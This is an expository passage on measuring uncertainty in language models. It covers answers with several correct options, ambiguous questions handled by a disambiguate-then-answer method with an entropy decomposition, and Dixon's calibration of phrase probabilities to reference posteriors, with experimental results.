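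The most probable concept may also be a refusal. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that entropy becomes a weaker warning sign as training makes models better at declining unanswerable questions, because their refusals have the same low entropy as their statements of known facts.

### Several right answers

Concept probability can also be low when every answer is right. Suppose a model is asked to name a moon of Mars and answers Phobos half the time and Deimos half the time. Its confidence is 0.5, but its accuracy is 1 because both are moons of Mars.

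If the question is instead which moon of Mars is larger, and the model again divides its answers equally, its accuracy is 0.5 because only Phobos is right. Both questions have the same concept probabilities, top-concept confidence and semantic entropy (0.69 nats), so a reader can't tell from these numbers that the model is guessing on one question and choosing freely on the other.

Confidence can fall much further when a question has more right answers. If a model is asked to name a planet and picks each of the eight with equal probability, its confidence is 0.125 even though it is always right.

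Questions with more than one right answer, like the moon question, make a model look underconfident in calibration tests. A model might answer a hundred questions with a confidence of 0.5, where eighty have one right answer and twenty have two. If it gets half of the eighty and all of the twenty right, its accuracy is 60%. But if the answer key lists only one moon, the marker will reject about half of the correct answers to the moon question, and the confidence of 0.5 will seem perfectly calibrated.

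Adding up the probabilities of all the right answers would solve the problem, but it requires knowing which answers are right. A system could instead use a separate prompt for each candidate, such as "Is Phobos a moon of Mars?" The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.98 for both Phobos and Deimos. These probabilities add up to 1.96, which is fine because both statements can be true. But they come from different prompts, so they need their own calibration test.

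### Unclear questions

A question can also have several right answers because it has several meanings. Cole and colleagues call doubt about what a question means denotational uncertainty, and doubt about the answer to a question with a settled meaning epistemic uncertainty. Their formula combines the two:

P(a | q) = Σ P(d | q) P(a | d), with the sum running over all interpretations d of the question q.

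One of their examples is "Where does the new fallout game take place?" Suppose a model interprets this as *Fallout 76* 60% of the time and *Fallout 4* 40% of the time, and always gives the right setting for that interpretation. It then answers Appalachia with probability 0.6 and Boston with probability 0.4. A model that always interpreted the question as *Fallout 76* but was uncertain about the setting could produce the same probabilities. The first case calls for asking the user which game they mean, and the second for looking up the answer.

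To tell these cases apart, a system has to make the interpretation explicit. Cole and colleagues use a method they call disambiguate-then-answer:

1. Show the model six worked examples, three of them with ambiguous questions that it should first restate more precisely.
2. Have the model restate the new question if necessary, then answer it.
3. Repeat this several times.
4. Count how often each final answer appears, whatever the interpretation.

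The last step gives a confidence score that covers both kinds of uncertainty, so the score alone doesn't separate them. The restated questions make it possible to do so with a standard identity from information theory:

entropy of the answers = Σ P(d | q) × (entropy of the answers under d) + information that d gives about the answer

The sum measures doubt about the answer once the meaning is settled. The last term measures how much of the disagreement comes from different readings of the question. For the model that knows both games, the total entropy is 0.67 nats, the sum is 0 and the last term is 0.67. For the model that is unsure where *Fallout 76* takes place, the sum is 0.67 and the last term is 0. Estimating the two parts requires several answers to each interpretation, so it takes more computation than estimating the overall concept probability.

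It also requires the model to recognise the possible meanings, which is difficult. Cole and colleagues tested whether their methods could predict which questions human annotators had labelled ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing "ambiguous". The researchers suggest that nearly all questions may be somewhat ambiguous.

Ambiguity is common in the datasets behind many results on concept probability. Annotators judged more than half of the questions in NQ-Open to be underspecified, so Cole and colleagues tested the language model PaLM separately on the clear questions. Counting how many samples matched the greedy answer gave a calibration error of 0.103, compared with 0.141 for sequence probability. On TriviaQA, where they didn't remove ambiguous questions, the errors were 0.052 and 0.205, a much larger gap. They think the remaining ambiguity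 may explain the larger gap, although the datasets also differ in other ways.

### Mapping phrases to a separate probability

Dixon's proposal starts from the correctness reading. It aims to estimate the probability of a state given the evidence, or posterior, which it defines without reference to the language model. The model's phrase probabilities are only measurements of this posterior.

In the clinical example of the patient's record, rewording the prompt changes the probabilities of the two urgent phrases from 0.45 and 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.40, while their sum stays at 0.60. But nothing about the grouping shows that 0.60 is the right probability of an urgent case. Dixon therefore adds a calibration step:

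1. Fix the possible states and decide which phrases express each one.
2. Add up the phrase probabilities for each state.
3. Set aside the probability of replies that express none of the states, and rescale the rest to add up to 1.
4. Convert the results to log ratios, ln(pₖ / p_K), which compare each state with a chosen reference state K.
5. Apply a linear formula, fitted on cases with known posteriors, that turns these log ratios into those of the posterior.

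In the example, rescaling gives 0.63 for urgent, 0.26 for routine and 0.11 for insufficient information. The calibrated posterior in Dixon's illustration is 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01, so urgent and routine are almost equally likely, which was not apparent from the phrase probabilities.

The first experiment compared phrase probabilities with percentages that the same model printed. The model classified 200 short market commentaries as favourable to risk, unfavourable, mixed or unclear. Phrase probabilities had an accuracy of 0.885 against the reference labels, compared with 0.815 for the printed percentages. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.011 to 0.126, so the advantage could be small. The reference labels came from a manual audit of what each commentary supported, so the test doesn't show that either method could predict the market.

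A second experiment used simulated cases whose exact posteriors were known. Dixon fitted the map on 240 cases for each of two small OpenAI models and tested it on 100 others. For each case, the method also produced a range designed to contain the true posterior 90% of the time. The ranges contained it in 94% of cases for one model and 90% for the other.

Before calibration, the entropy of the models' answer probabilities had almost no correlation (−0.001) with the entropy of the true posterior, which measures how uncertain the evidence left the question. After calibration, the correlation was 0.742. The models were permitted only three replies, one for each state, so probability split among synonyms can't explain the initial lack of correlation.

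Averaging five repeated measurements removed only 1% to 2% of the squared error, because the rest came from stable differences between the estimates and the true posteriors.

Dixon also tested rewording on 24 cases, with two repeats each. After ordinary paraphrases, the estimates stayed within a preset margin 93.8% of the time for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence came before the definitions of the states, these figures fell to 70.8% and 81.3%, although the information was the same. A map fitted with one prompt layout may need refitting for another. In a separate test with 12 cases, contradictory evidence moved the estimates in the right direction 95.8% and 100% of the time.

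The main practical obstacle is getting the reference posteriors needed to fit the map. A simulation provides them exactly. In medicine, they might come from a diagnostic model that experts have reviewed, but for most chatbot questions no such reference exists. A developer who knows only the correct answers can still learn how often answers with a given concept probability are right. But this rate is an average over many questions, and the strength of the evidence may differ greatly between two questions with the same concept probability.
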